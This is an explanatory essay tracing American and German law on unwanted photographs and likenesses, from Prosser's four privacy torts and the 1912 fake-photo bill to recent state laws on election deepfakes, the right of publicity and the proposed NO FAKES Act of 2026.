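### Prosser's four torts

By 1960 the common-law cases involved much more than photographs. Prosser concluded that they covered four separate wrongs with little in common except the name. Salem Press notes that he had done the research for the *Restatement of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, and that his four categories have guided privacy law ever since.

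*Intrusion* means invading someone's private space or affairs, whether or not anything is published. In *De May v. Roberts* (1881), for example, a Michigan doctor brought an untrained young man to a woman's home while she was giving birth, and she assumed he was a medical assistant. *Public disclosure of private facts* means publishing true information about someone's private life. The plaintiff in *Barber v. Time* (1942) was in hospital with a rare illness that made her lose weight however much she ate. *Time* printed her name and a photograph taken in her hospital room against her wishes. Missouri's highest court upheld her claim, reasoning that the magazine could have described the illness without identifying her.

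*False light* covers publicity that gives a misleading impression of someone. In *Leverton v. Curtis Publishing* (1951), a girl won damages over a magazine's use of her photograph to illustrate an article on careless pedestrians. The photograph came from an accident in which a car had nearly run her over through no fault of her own. A newspaper had lawfully printed the photograph twenty months before the magazine used it. *Appropriation* is the use of someone's name or likeness for one's own benefit, as in Pavesich's case. Beginning with the *Haelan* decision of 1953, celebrities turned this tort into a property right they could sell.

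Richards and Solove (2010) argue in *Prosser's Mixed Legacy* that Prosser gave privacy law order and legitimacy but also limited its growth, because judges treated his four categories as complete. The categories made it easier for publishers to win. A complaint about an embarrassing snapshot could fail as intrusion because the photographer had stood in the street, as disclosure because the scene was already visible, as false light because the picture was accurate, and as appropriation because it advertised nothing.

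Prosser endorsed the public place rule, reasoning that a photograph taken in the street only records what anyone present could see. The California Supreme Court applied the rule in *Gill v. Hearst* (1953), after a magazine published a photograph of a couple embracing at their ice-cream stand in a Los Angeles market. The court held that the couple had no claim over the picture alone because they had shown their affection in public. The year before, however, it had let them sue another magazine over the same picture because the accompanying article used it to illustrate the wrong kind of love.

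Judges made a few exceptions. In 1964 Alabama's highest court upheld damages for a woman whom a newspaper had photographed at a county fair as a jet of air lifted her dress. People in candid pictures otherwise usually had no legal remedy. Parker faced this problem himself when he ran for president in 1904 and complained that photographers would not leave him alone. He told reporters that he reserved the right to put his hands in his pockets without fear of being photographed. Roberson replied publicly that Parker had "no such right", according to Smithsonian magazine.

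Publishers sued for revealing private facts could also plead newsworthiness, a defence that applies if the public has a legitimate interest in those facts. Judges were reluctant to overrule editors about what interested the public, and in 1966 the law professor Harry Kalven wondered whether the defence would effectively eliminate the disclosure tort. In *Time, Inc. v. Hill* (1967), the Supreme Court narrowed the false light tort by requiring people in stories of public interest to prove that the publisher knew the account was false or recklessly disregarded the truth.

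These rules protected much useful journalism and street photography, but they left most of Warren and Brandeis's original complaint unanswered. The law worked best against advertisers, but Barbas finds that both unauthorised commercial uses and lawsuits over them increased as advertising grew. Legislatures did not return to the problem of intrusive photographers until much later, when they passed anti-paparazzi laws.

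For generative AI, the advertising cases are the more reliable guide. A company that puts a fake endorsement in an advertisement is in much the same position as the flour mill. The public place rule is a poor guide to fakes because its only justification is that a camera records something people could have seen. False light fits fakes better, but it may not help if the maker labels the image as fake, since viewers would not be misled. Goodyear wants courts to restore the older concern with dignity so that people can also sue over non-commercial deepfakes. The history is good evidence for his view of the early law's purpose, but weaker evidence that courts would apply that law widely.

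### Germany's consent rule

Germany chose a broader rule. In 1898 two photographers slipped into the room where Otto von Bismarck lay dead and photographed his body. His family obtained a court order against them, but the judges had to rely on the trespass because no law clearly protected his image. A 1907 statute added that protection by prohibiting anyone from distributing or publicly displaying a person's portrait without that person's consent. For ten years after a death, the relatives must consent instead.

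The rule applies whether or not the picture is used to sell something, so it would have covered both Roberson's portrait and an embarrassing snapshot in a newspaper. It does not forbid taking the picture. It has exceptions for people and events of contemporary history, people who appear only incidentally in a view, public gatherings and some works of art. Even then, publication is unlawful if it would harm a legitimate interest of the person shown. Under the German rule, a publisher without consent needed an exception, whereas American law left the person pictured to find a tort that fitted her complaint.

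The exceptions still left judges with difficult decisions about news. German courts classed Princess Caroline of Monaco as a figure of contemporary history, and so long allowed magazines to print many photographs of her daily life. In 2004 the European Court of Human Rights held that this gave her too little protection, since pictures of her shopping or on holiday contributed nothing to public debate.

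The "Technoviking" case shows how the German approach works online. Matthias Fritsch filmed a bare-chested man dancing at a Berlin street parade in 2000, and the clip later made the man famous under that name. The man sued, and a Berlin court ordered Fritsch to hand over what he had earned from YouTube advertisements, according to the History News Network. The same article contrasts this with the case of Lilly Simon, whom a stranger filmed on the New York subway in 2022. The stranger posted the video on TikTok and speculated that tumours caused by her genetic condition were monkeypox. New York's statute would probably not have helped her, because the post advertised nothing. The video eventually disappeared, but only after spreading widely. The Berlin judgment also came after the clip had spread, and it bound only Fritsch, not the many strangers who had already copied it.

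## Attempts to ban cameras and faked photographs

The privacy torts let people sue after a picture of them had appeared. Some resorts tried to stop photographers earlier by banning cameras from the beach, and members of Congress twice proposed outlawing certain kinds of pictures. These efforts had little lasting effect. The 1912 bill is still worth examining because states have since written election deepfake laws with similar provisions, and some of those laws have had setbacks in court.

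### Camera bans at beaches and monuments

In July 1891 James Bradley, the founder of the New Jersey resort of Asbury Park, banned Kodaks from its beach and told the police to arrest anyone they caught taking snapshots. American Journal of Photography's *No Kodaks There* reported that some women had given up bathing for fear of ending up in a stranger's album. It also repeated a suspicion that Bradley imposed the ban to placate the women he had ordered to wear stockings in the water.

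A resort also posted a notice forbidding Kodaks on the beach, and the Washington Monument had a temporary camera ban, according to a PBS history quoted in Boing Boing's *Cameraphone hysteria recapitulates portable camera hysteria of 1888* (2004).

These bans addressed the harm more directly than contract law did, because they applied even to a photographer who had never met the bather. A policeman could also see who was holding a camera, unless it was one of the disguised "detective" models. But the bans also stopped parents from photographing their own children, and they applied only on the beach. The surviving notices and jokes don't record how many people the police arrested or when the bans lapsed. Resorts depended on visitors, and as more of them owned cameras, a ban probably became bad for business. Museums and theatres still restrict photography on their own premises, where staff can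 enforce the rule.

### The bills of 1888 and 1912

In 1888 the Republican congressman John Robert Thomas introduced the "Bill to Protect Ladies", which dealt only with advertising. According to Bunk, an American history website, it promised women protection from "vulgar and unauthorized use" of their likenesses. New York adopted the same limit fifteen years later, and it worked fairly well there. The bill also covered only women in American citizens' families, which was harder to defend. This treated a woman's face much like her husband's or father's property, and the bill would not have protected Paolo Pavesich, the artist in the insurance advertisement.

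The bill of 1912 began with souvenir postcards that showed tourists in Washington shaking hands with President William Howard Taft, whom they had never met. Dominion's *Faked Photographs* (1912), a New Zealand newspaper's reprint of a dispatch from Washington, reports that the cards sold especially well to newlyweds. A prosecutor warned the photographer to leave Taft out. The photographer appealed to the White House, but Taft backed the prosecutor.

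No law clearly forbade the postcards. The dispatch mentions a recent Supreme Court ruling that a person's photograph is his own property, but this was probably a garbled account of the 1911 decision that upheld New York's advertising statute. That decision created no such property right, and the statute did not apply in Washington. Even without a law, pressure from officials could stop sales. The dispatch also describes a faked photograph of Theodore Roosevelt chatting with the driver of a coal wagon. Roosevelt didn't object to being shown with the driver, but he insisted that the meeting had never happened, and sales stopped.

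Then a fugitive wanted for human trafficking turned out to have a fake photograph of himself with Taft, which he had reportedly used to win his victims' trust. According to Freethink's *America tried to ban fake photos in 1912*, the Justice Department drafted a bill in response. Senator Henry Cabot Lodge, who had reportedly found a fake photograph of himself with a stranger, introduced the bill on 29 July 1912.

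The bill's stated purpose was "to prohibit the making, showing, or distributing of fraudulent photographs". It would have banned people from acting "to make, sell, publish, or show" any "fraudulent or untrue photograph", or a picture passing for a photograph, of anyone who had not first given permission. Violating it would have been a crime punishable by up to six months in jail or a fine of up to $1,000, about $31,800 today.

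The Senate apparently never voted on the bill, which would have lapsed when that Congress ended on 4 March 1913, the day Woodrow Wilson became president. On 7 March, a Pennsylvania newspaper reported a trade in fake photographs showing visitors with Wilson.

### What the 1912 bill would have covered

Six weeks after Lodge introduced his bill, the *New-York Tribune* printed three pictures under the headline "The Race For The White House". PetaPixel's *113 Years Ago, the US Tried to Outlaw Fake Photographs* describes Taft on an elephant, Wilson on a donkey and Roosevelt riding a moose through water. Few readers can have believed the Roosevelt picture was real, but it was an untrue photograph of him, so under the bill the publisher and the firm that made it would have risked prosecution unless he had given permission. A sympathetic judge might have read the bill as covering only deception, but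 that reading would have made the word "untrue" redundant alongside "fraudulent".

Retouching would have caused more trouble because it was so common. In 1884 the engraver Stephen Horgan wrote that newspapers altered every photograph to some degree before printing it, according to Cardiff University's *Deepfakes and the History of Faked Photography* (2023). People in news pictures usually hadn't agreed to the changes, unlike studio customers who asked for a slimmer waist. *American Photography* called the bill "indefensible" and warned that photographers and publishers would be "continually liable to blackmailing suits". That fear was reasonable, since almost any published picture could count as untrue.

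The best argument for Lodge's bill was that it would have covered political montages, which could do far more damage than a postcard of Taft. After the Paris Commune of 1871, the photographer Eugène Appert posed actors at the scenes of the Commune's alleged atrocities, then pasted photographs of real communards' heads onto the actors' bodies. He had taken some of those photographs in prison. Much of the French public seems to have believed the results.

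Even so, the consent rule gave control to the person shown and did not protect the people who were fooled. Pessimists Archive's *The 1912 War on Fake Photos* describes a picture, which it dates to 1913, of Taft riding a carabao, the national animal of the Philippines. Someone had cut Taft out of a 1908 photograph of him riding a horse, perhaps to win goodwill among Filipinos. The bill would have allowed this picture if Taft had consented, though it misled viewers as much as the postcards did. The fugitive's victims needed protection whether or not Taft had agreed to the photograph.

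Other laws already covered much of what swindlers did with fakes. State laws punished obtaining money by false pretences, and a federal law of 1872 punished mail fraud. The Mann Act of 1910 made it a crime to take women across state lines for prostitution. According to Smithsonian magazine, the anti-obscenity campaigner Anthony Comstock had an amateur photographer arrested in 1888 for selling pictures that put women's heads on other women's naked bodies. In 1891 Chicago police arrested a gang that sold fake nudes of society women. Blackmail laws covered a gang that threatened in 1905 to circulate indecent fakes.

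These laws punished what people did with a fake, so a court did not have to decide how much retouching made a picture untrue. They had gaps. Obscenity law, for example, treated a fake nude as an offence against public morals and gave the woman no compensation. Congress could have closed that gap with a much narrower bill. Congress also had full legislative power only over places such as the District of Columbia, where the souvenir trade was, and in 1912 its power to punish someone for showing a photograph in Ohio was doubtful.

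Professional standards may have mattered more than any statute in dealing with faked news photographs. The historian Andie Tucher, whose work Cardiff University summarises, argues that photographers' debates about faking in the 1880s and 1890s led to shared rules and eventually to photojournalism as a profession. Yet in the 1920s the *New York Evening Graphic* still illustrated scandals with staged composites that it presented as genuine. Professional standards have even less effect on an anonymous account with no editor and no reputation to lose.

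### Why the First Amendment protects some lies

The First Amendment would probably not have stopped Lodge's bill in 1912. The Supreme Court had not yet struck down a law for violating free speech, and in 1915 it held that films were not part of the press. A similar ban today would have to be consistent with *United States v. Alvarez* (2012).

Xavier Alvarez, a board member of a California water district, told a public meeting in 2007 that he held the Medal of Honor. He had never served in the military. Prosecutors charged him under the Stolen Valor Act, which made it a crime to lie about receiving military decorations. The Supreme Court struck the Act down by six votes to three.

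Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for four of the six, held that a statement does not lose constitutional protection merely because it is false. The government can punish fraud, perjury and defamation because those lies cause a further injury, such as the loss of money or reputation. Without that requirement, he reasoned, officials could list subjects on which lying is a crime. He also thought that truthful speech could counter Alvarez, whom others had already exposed and ridiculed, and that the government could publish a database of medal winners.

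Justices Stephen Breyer and Elena Kagan agreed with the result but applied a less demanding test. Breyer accepted that a political lie may change votes, but he thought criminal prosecution was especially dangerous in politics because officials might use it against their opponents. No opinion had five votes, so lower courts still disagree about how strict the test should be. Congress replaced the Act in 2013 with one that punishes people who lie about medals to obtain money or another tangible benefit.

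The appeals court that covers Minnesota applied the same reasoning to elections in *281 Care Committee v. Arneson* (2014), when it struck down a state ban on knowingly false campaign claims about ballot questions. States can argue that a deepfake differs from a false claim because viewers think they are watching the candidate speak. Kennedy left laws against impersonating government officials in place, which gives that argument some support. The argument is strongest when the fake looks genuine, and it hardly applies to an obvious parody.

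### California's two laws

In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political parodies, posted an AI-generated video in which Vice President Kamala Harris appeared to insult herself. He labelled it a parody, but Elon Musk shared it on his social network, X, without saying it was a parody. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, said such videos should be illegal, and in September he signed two bills on election deepfakes.

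The first, AB 2839, applied to people who distributed deceptive election content, generally in the 120 days before a vote, knowing it was false or recklessly disregarding the truth. Candidates and anyone who received the content could sue. Parody was lawful only with a label at least as large as the largest other text in the video. Kohls sued at once, and in October 2024 the federal judge John Mendez blocked nearly all of the law. He called most of it "a hammer instead of a scalpel" and found that the required label would have filled the screen in Kohls's video. He also noted that candidates could already sue for defamation or invasion of privacy. In August 2025 he struck the law down under the First Amendment.

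The companion law, AB 2655, required large platforms to remove certain election deepfakes within 72 hours of a complaint and to label others. It exempted parody and targeted platforms, which are much easier to find than anonymous users. But Mendez struck it down in August 2025 because it conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that shields online services, and he did not decide whether it also violated free speech. California's rules for speakers and for hosts had therefore both failed, for different reasons.

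### Minnesota's law and the two challenges

Minnesota's 2023 law on election deepfakes is narrower than Lodge's bill but keeps his consent rule. The law makes it a crime to share a deepfake within 90 days before an election, without the consent of the person shown and with intent to injure a candidate or influence the result. The sharer must know, or have reason to know, that it is a deepfake, and it must be realistic enough to convince a reasonable person. In 2024 the legislature extended the ban to periods before party conventions and during absentee voting. A state or local candidate who breaks the law forfeits the nomination or office.

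Kohls challenged this law too, with Mary Franson, a Minnesota legislator who had reposted the Harris video without a label. The trial judge, Laura Provinzino, refused to suspend the law, and the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, agreed on 9 February 2026. According to the ruling, quoted at length in the Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law*, Kohls could not sue because the law did not cover his video. Because of his parody label, a reasonable person would not take it as real. He argued that the law would discourage others from sharing his work, but he had no evidence of this, and users had reposted the Harris video more than 240,000 times.

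Franson could sue, since her unlabelled post arguably broke the law. She lost because she had waited sixteen months to sue without a good explanation, and she had voted for the law. The judges declined to give "guidance" on free speech and sent the case back to the lower court, where Franson can still seek a permanent injunction. The ruling is therefore weak evidence that such laws are constitutional. But it gives parody makers a fairly clear way to stay within Minnesota's law.

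X Corp., which runs Musk's network, brought the other challenge. In late 2025 Provinzino rejected its Section 230 claim because X had not shown that it distributed deepfakes with the intent to affect an election, according to MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*. She did not rule on its First Amendment claim. The intent requirement also limits the law's usefulness, because a platform that is indifferent to why its users post deepfakes faces little risk of liability.

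### When the truth arrives too late

States defending these laws argue that labels and fact-checks can't repair the damage if a fake appears just before a vote. Two days before Slovakia's 2023 election, a fake recording circulated in which the opposition leader Michal Šimečka seemed to discuss buying votes. Slovak law restricted campaigning in those last days, which made it harder to reply. His party lost, though nobody has shown that the recording caused the loss. Labels also don't always reach viewers. Franson's followers saw the Harris video without the label Kohls had given it.

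Minnesota's evidence on this point came partly from Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies deception, but Provinzino excluded his statement because it cited articles that ChatGPT had invented.

The argument about timing works for the last few days of a campaign, but it doesn't justify periods of 90 or 120 days. The Harris video appeared 102 days before the election, which left plenty of time to answer it. Legal remedies can also come too late. If someone had complained to a platform under AB 2655 on the Saturday before a Tuesday election, the 72-hour deadline could have fallen on election day, and a criminal trial would come months later.

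States have a stronger legal basis for banning fakes that mislead people about how or when to vote. In *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018), the Supreme Court said it did not doubt that states could ban messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures. In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received calls that used a clone of President Joe Biden's voice to urge them to skip the primary and save their votes for November. The Federal Communications Commission fined Steve Kramer, the consultant behind the calls, $6 million under existing rules against disguising a caller's number. In 2025, a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate.

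## From privacy to a property right in one's likeness

Privacy law treated unwanted publicity as an injury to a person's feelings. That fit the complaint of Abigail Roberson, the teenager on the flour advertisement, but film stars and athletes made their living from publicity. They objected to advertisements mostly because nobody had paid them, and judges were not always sympathetic.

Davey O'Brien, a college football star, found his photograph on a Pabst beer calendar for 1939. He belonged to a group that urged young people not to drink, and he had turned down offers to endorse beer. A federal appeals court still ruled against him in *O'Brien v. Pabst Sales Co.* (1941), partly because the calendar gave him only the kind of publicity "he had been constantly seeking and receiving". A dissenting judge thought O'Brien had a right, separate from privacy, to charge for the commercial use of his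 picture.

Privacy law also kept celebrities from selling exclusive rights to their likeness. An advertiser pays more for a famous face if its competitors can't use it. The right of privacy was personal, so a celebrity who signed a contract with an advertiser was only promising not to sue it. The advertiser got no right of its own to stop others from using the celebrity's likeness.

### The baseball card case

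Haelan Laboratories, which sold chewing gum with baseball cards, paid players for the exclusive right to use their photographs with gum. Its rival Topps signed some of the same players. Haelan could sue Topps for persuading players to break their contracts, but an independent company had obtained some of the permissions and passed them to Topps, so Topps might not have persuaded those players to do so. Topps argued that Haelan had no other claim, because New York's 1903 statute protected only the players' feelings.

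In *Haelan Laboratories v. Topps Chewing Gum* (1953), Judge Jerome Frank held that a person has, besides his right of privacy, a right in the publicity value of his photograph, and can grant it exclusively to someone else. He called this a "right of publicity". He reasoned that ballplayers and actors were not hurt by seeing their pictures in print, but would earn nothing from them unless they could sell an advertiser exclusive rights. Haelan could therefore sue Topps directly.

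A gum company was the first to win under the new right, and the players were not parties to the case. *Haelan* mattered more for its idea than for its authority. In 1954 Melville Nimmer, then a lawyer for Paramount Pictures, published the article that did most to promote the right, and other states gradually adopted it, but New York did not. Frank had been predicting how New York's judges would rule, but in *Stephano v. News Group Publications* (1984) the state's highest court held that the 1903 statute was the only source of such claims.

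### A cannonball, a singer and a robot

The Supreme Court has decided only one case on the right of publicity. It concerned Hugo Zacchini's act, in which he was shot from a cannon into a net about 200 feet away. At an Ohio county fair in 1972, Zacchini asked a television reporter not to film the act. The reporter returned the next day and filmed it anyway with a portable movie camera, and the station showed the whole fifteen-second act on the evening news.

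In *Zacchini v. Scripps-Howard Broadcasting* (1977), the Court held 5–4 that the First Amendment did not stop Ohio from making the station pay. Justice Byron White compared Zacchini's right to a patent or copyright because it let a performer profit from his own effort and so encouraged him to perform. Justice Lewis Powell, dissenting, feared that stations would drop legitimate news film if they could not tell what would get them sued.

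According to Goodyear, lawyers increasingly described the right as intellectual property and tied it to money after *Zacchini*. The ruling itself was narrower, since it concerned a station that had broadcast an entire act people would otherwise have paid to see. A deepfake usually doesn't copy an existing performance, so the case is little help in deciding whether a state can punish one.

Later judges extended the right from photographs to imitations. In the 1980s an advertising agency wanted Bette Midler to sing "Do You Want to Dance" in a car commercial for Ford. Her manager refused, so the agency hired one of her former backing singers and told her to sound as much like Midler as she could. The agency had permission to use the song, and the commercial did not use Midler's name, picture or voice. A federal appeals court nonetheless let her sue in *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988), holding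 that an advertiser may not deliberately imitate a widely known singer's distinctive voice to sell a product. A jury awarded her $400,000.

Four years later the same court went much further in *White v. Samsung* (1992). Samsung had advertised a video recorder with a picture of a robot in a blonde wig, gown and jewellery, standing beside the letter board from the game show *Wheel of Fortune*. Vanna White, who turned the letters on the show, sued. The court agreed with Samsung that the robot was not her "likeness" under California's statute, but held that the state's judge-made right protected her identity more generally. She later won $403,000.

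Judge Alex Kozinski thought the full court should have reheard the case. "Overprotecting intellectual property is as harmful as underprotecting it," he wrote in his 1993 dissent. He objected that advertisers could now be liable merely for reminding people of a celebrity, and that the majority had created a right without the limits Congress had built into copyright, such as fair use. He added that national advertisers would have to follow the law of the most restrictive state.

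His criticism of *White* is persuasive. Few readers could have thought that White had posed for the picture or endorsed the recorder, and she did not own the wig, the gown or the set. *Midler* is easier to defend because the agency wanted listeners to think they were hearing Midler, and many probably did. It is also the closer precedent for voice cloning, in which software imitates a voice as the backing singer did.

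### Rights that outlast their owners

Heirs can inherit a property right, but not a privacy claim for hurt feelings. When Bela Lugosi's widow and son sued Universal for licensing merchandise with his likeness as Dracula, California's Supreme Court held in 1979 that his right to control the use of his likeness had ended at his death. The legislature reversed that result in 1984 by giving heirs fifty years of control, which it later extended to seventy. Tennessee passed its own statute the same year, after courts had disagreed about who could sell Elvis Presley souvenirs. It gave heirs control for ten years, and after that for as long as they kept using the name or likeness commercially.

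Rights in a dead celebrity's likeness often benefit people the celebrity never chose. Marilyn Monroe left most of her estate to her acting teacher, Lee Strasberg. When he died in 1982, his share passed to his widow, whom he had married after Monroe's death. The company that managed the estate later tried to control licences for photographs of Monroe, including those in the archive of the photographer Milton Greene. It lost in 2012 because Monroe's executors had told California's tax authorities that she was a New Yorker, and New York did not then recognise such rights after death.

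Treating a likeness as property also makes it taxable. After Michael Jackson died, the Internal Revenue Service argued that his name and likeness were worth $161 million, but the US Tax Court valued them at about $4 million in 2021. A family that doesn't want a dead relative used in advertisements may have to license the likeness anyway to pay the tax.

### The transformative-use test

California needed a way to stop the right of publicity from covering every picture of a famous person. The artist Gary Saderup had drawn the Three Stooges in charcoal and sold the drawing as lithographs and on T-shirts. In *Comedy III Productions v. Gary Saderup* (2001), the state's Supreme Court borrowed an idea from fair use and asked whether the celebrity's likeness was one of the raw materials of an original work or the "very sum and substance" of it. In close cases, judges could also ask whether the work's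 value came mainly from the celebrity's fame or from something else, such as the artist's skill or reputation. Saderup lost because his drawing, though skillful, simply showed the Stooges as they looked. The court suggested that Andy Warhol's celebrity portraits would pass because Warhol used the faces to comment on fame.

A lawsuit over the 2009 video game *Band Hero* shows how the test applies to a digital replica. The rock group No Doubt had let the publisher, Activision, scan its members to make animated versions of them for the game. The group sued after discovering that players could make these figures perform other bands' songs. In 2011, a California appeals court applied *Comedy III* and held that the game's creative surroundings did not transform the musicians' likenesses. Activision had added elaborate scenery and a great deal of original programming, but the figures were accurate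 copies of the musicians doing what had made them famous.

The same reasoning would count against someone who writes a new song and has a cloned voice sing it, at least if people listen mainly for the voice. But the test measures distortion better than public value. A cartoonist who draws a senator with the body of a worm will probably pass, while a serious film that uses an accurate replica of the senator is less likely to, though it may tell viewers more about him.

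### Did the right protect people or famous names?

Ordinary people have sometimes benefited. When Facebook showed users' names and faces beside advertisements for businesses they had "liked", users sued under California's statute, and in 2013 a judge approved a $20 million settlement. People who filed claims received about $15 each, although the statute sets minimum damages of $750. The large individual awards have gone to people like Midler and White. Advertisers imitated them because they were famous, and juries could put a value on that fame.

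The legal historian Jennifer Rothman argues in *The Right of Publicity* (2018) that separating publicity from privacy was a mistake. She considers a transferable right unnecessary, because courts had already allowed some celebrities to recover under privacy law, and dangerous, because whoever acquires the right can control the person it came from. A young singer might sign it over to a manager or record company, and creditors or a divorcing spouse might claim it. In 2006 Ronald Goldman's family, which held a large wrongful-death judgment against O. J. Simpson, asked a Los Angeles judge to give it Simpson's right of publicity. The judge refused, but the request followed naturally from calling the right property.

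The record supports Rothman's view on transfer more than her view on whether some commercial claim was needed. O'Brien's defeat shows that privacy law could fail a famous person with a reasonable complaint. The rights to be paid for and to license the use of his likeness would have helped him, and the law could grant both without letting anyone sell the whole right permanently.

### From advertisements to digital replicas

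Tennessee's Ensuring Likeness, Voice and Image Security (ELVIS) Act, signed in March 2024, extended the state's 1984 law to voices, including simulated ones. The older law dealt mainly with advertising and fundraising. The new one also covers people who knowingly publish or distribute an unauthorised imitation, and companies that supply tools whose main purpose is to make one. According to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026), a section of the act is meant to protect record labels with artist contracts. The labels' interest is much like Haelan's, since they have paid for exclusive access to a performer.

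Denmark's government proposed a broader rule in June 2025. Its draft amendment to the copyright act would let anyone, famous or not, object when someone publishes a realistic digital imitation of their face or voice without consent. Protection would continue for fifty years after death, with exceptions for satire, parody and similar uses. The amendment would apply the consent principle in Germany's 1907 statute, which covered real portraits, to digital imitations. The draft set a target start date of 31 March 2026, but that does not establish that the law took effect.

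U.S. Senator Chris Coons and colleagues from both parties introduced the *NO FAKES Act of 2026*, the latest version of a federal bill, on 20 May 2026. It would give every individual the right to authorise digital replicas of their voice or visual likeness. Under the bill, a digital replica is a computer-generated, "highly realistic" representation that is readily identifiable as that person and either shows something the person did not perform or materially changes something they did.

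This definition is narrower than the California cases because it would cover neither Samsung's robot, which was not realistic, nor Midler's imitator, who was human. But the right would be broader in that it would not be limited to advertising. Someone who posts a convincing fake of a classmate could be liable even if they sell nothing and the classmate is not famous. Under the bill, liability begins when someone makes a replica available to the public, so making one and keeping it private would remain lawful.

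### Licences under the bill

The bill calls the new right property but restricts what its owner can do with it. A living person could not sell the right outright. In June, a committee revised the bill so that nobody could take the right through bankruptcy, a court order or other legal process, which addresses the problem in the Simpson case. A licence would have to be in writing, describe the intended uses with reasonable specificity, and last no more than ten years. For a child, the limit would be five years, a court would have to approve the licence, and it would end when the child turned eighteen.

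These limits address a bargaining problem. During the 2023 actors' strike, the union SAG-AFTRA said that studios wanted to scan background actors for one day's pay and reuse the scans indefinitely. The studios denied it. Matthew Kugler, a law professor, and Alice Preminger have argued that publicity rights can protect actors from deepfakes. Kugler has also examined overbroad licences. An actor who needs the job may sign whatever licence the studio offers, and if it covers every use of her likeness, her publicity right won't protect her from the studio.

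The U.S. Senate bill only partly solves this. The meaning of "reasonably specific" is open to dispute. An exclusive licence could still cover most of a performer's work for ten years, and the parties could then sign another. A studio could also keep using an existing replica under the old terms after the licence expired. The limits on length and wording do not apply to licences under a union agreement that deals with digital replicas, presumably because a union can bargain harder than one actor.

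Heirs would hold the right for ten years after a death. They could renew it for five years at a time, up to seventy years after the death, by showing that authorised public use had continued. Under the committee's revision, they would only need to show that a recording or film in which the person is identifiable was still on sale. An ordinary family would usually lose control after ten years, while a famous performer's estate could renew the right by keeping old films available. Because the bill also covers people who are already dead, Monroe's estate could obtain a right over digital replicas of her until 2032, fifty years after Strasberg's death.

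### Exceptions, removal and damages

The bill lists the uses it permits instead of using California's transformative-use test. These include news reports to which the replica is relevant, commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire, parody, and fleeting or negligible uses. Documentaries and biographical films may also use a replica, even if some scenes are fictional, unless the replica gives the false impression that the person took part. None of these exceptions applies to sexually explicit replicas.

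A label saying that AI made the picture would be no defence. This makes sense for a singer whose cloned voice competes with her own records, since buyers may not care that it is a clone. It is harder to justify for fakes that harm people only by deceiving viewers. Christopher Kohls's parody label took his Harris video outside Minnesota's election law, but it would not be enough here. He would have to show that the video was "bona fide" parody "consistent with the public interest", which is a vaguer test.

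The bill is more lenient toward software makers than toward people who post fakes. A company would be liable for a tool only if it designed the tool primarily to imitate specifically identified people without permission, if the tool had little other commercial use, or if the company marketed it for that purpose. The maker of a general image generator would normally not be liable. Perhaps the maker of a tool that imitates anyone whose picture a user uploads would not be liable either, because the maker has not identified a particular victim. The committee also protected people whose invented character resembles an unknown person by coincidence.

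Online services would have to remove a replica as soon as feasible after receiving a proper complaint. Sites that mainly host users' uploads would also have to remove later copies that match its digital fingerprint, a code that identifies the file. Earlier drafts gave the person who posted the material no formal way to object, according to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*. The 2026 bill adds a counter-notice modelled on copyright law.

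The person who replies to a complaint would face a heavier burden than the person who makes it. The complainant can sign electronically and must state a good-faith belief that the replica is unauthorised and that no exception applies. The person who replies must sign on paper in front of a notary, swear to the facts under penalty of perjury, accept the jurisdiction of a federal court and supply an address that the service will pass to the complainant. An anonymous satirist would therefore have to reveal his identity to contest a removal. Even then, the service could choose not to restore the work, and it would have to wait at least fourteen days before restoring it.

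A successful plaintiff would receive the larger of two sums. One is the actual damage plus any profits from the fake that the damages do not already include. The other is a fixed amount that depends on the defendant:

| Defendant | For a replica | For a prohibited tool |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | $5,000 per work | $5,000 |
| Company that is not an online service | $25,000 per work | $25,000 |
| Online service that tried in good faith to comply | $25,000 per work | $25,000 |
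| Online service that did not | $5,000 per display or copy, up to $750,000 per work | $750,000 |

Courts could add punitive damages for wilful violations. Winning plaintiffs would recover their lawyers' fees, but winning defendants would recover theirs only if the plaintiff had sued in bad faith. The fixed sums matter for ordinary people because, unlike Midler, they can't show what an advertiser would have paid for their voice.

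### The dispute over censorship

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, opposes the bill. Writing for the group in *Tell Congress*, Trendacosta (2026) argues that it would add another layer of internet censorship instead of dealing with the real privacy harms. Mullin (2026), in *The NO FAKES Act Could Silence Satire, Commentary, And News*, predicts a "heckler's veto", in which platforms remove lawful speech before checking it. NetChoice, a technology trade group, told Roll Call that the financial incentives would lead platforms to remove too much and that the counter-notice system was unworkable.

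Coons replied that the bill already protects free speech. He told the committee that parody, satire, documentaries, biographical films and newscasts are "all protected", according to CyberScoop, and pointed to the counter-notices and the exemption for research libraries. The bill would also impose a penalty of at least $25,000 for each false complaint, and would treat a complainant who failed to consider the exceptions in good faith as having lied. These penalties could deter companies that send complaints in bulk.

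The critics have the stronger argument about incentives. A judge can use the exceptions to decide what is lawful, but a platform's employee must decide long before any judge does. Her employer may owe $25,000 and the other side's legal fees if she wrongly leaves a fake online, but owes nothing under the bill if she wrongly removes a parody. Mullin's objection that the bill does not protect a platform's judgement is mostly right. A platform that reasonably believed the material was not a digital replica would owe only actual damages. That limit does not apply if the platform recognised a replica and reasonably believed it was parody, which is the kind of case that worries the EFF.

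Supporters argue more convincingly that some federal rule is needed. In Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of a Senate hearing, Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, one of the bill's sponsors, describes the harm that unauthorised replicas do to her state's musicians. The record industry's trade association argues that the bill would let every American control their voice and likeness, according to MusicRow's *Unanimous Senate Action Advances NO FAKES Act Toward Passage* (2026). More than 16,000 people signed SAG-AFTRA's letter of support. YouTube and TikTok also back the bill, though large platforms may be able to afford removal systems more easily than their smaller competitors.

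The bill also would not create a single national rule. The Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* says that it would override future state laws on digital replicas. But states could keep claims that existed on 2 January 2025, including those under the ELVIS Act, and could still pass laws on sexual or election-related replicas. Kozinski's complaint that national companies have to follow the strictest state's law would therefore still apply.

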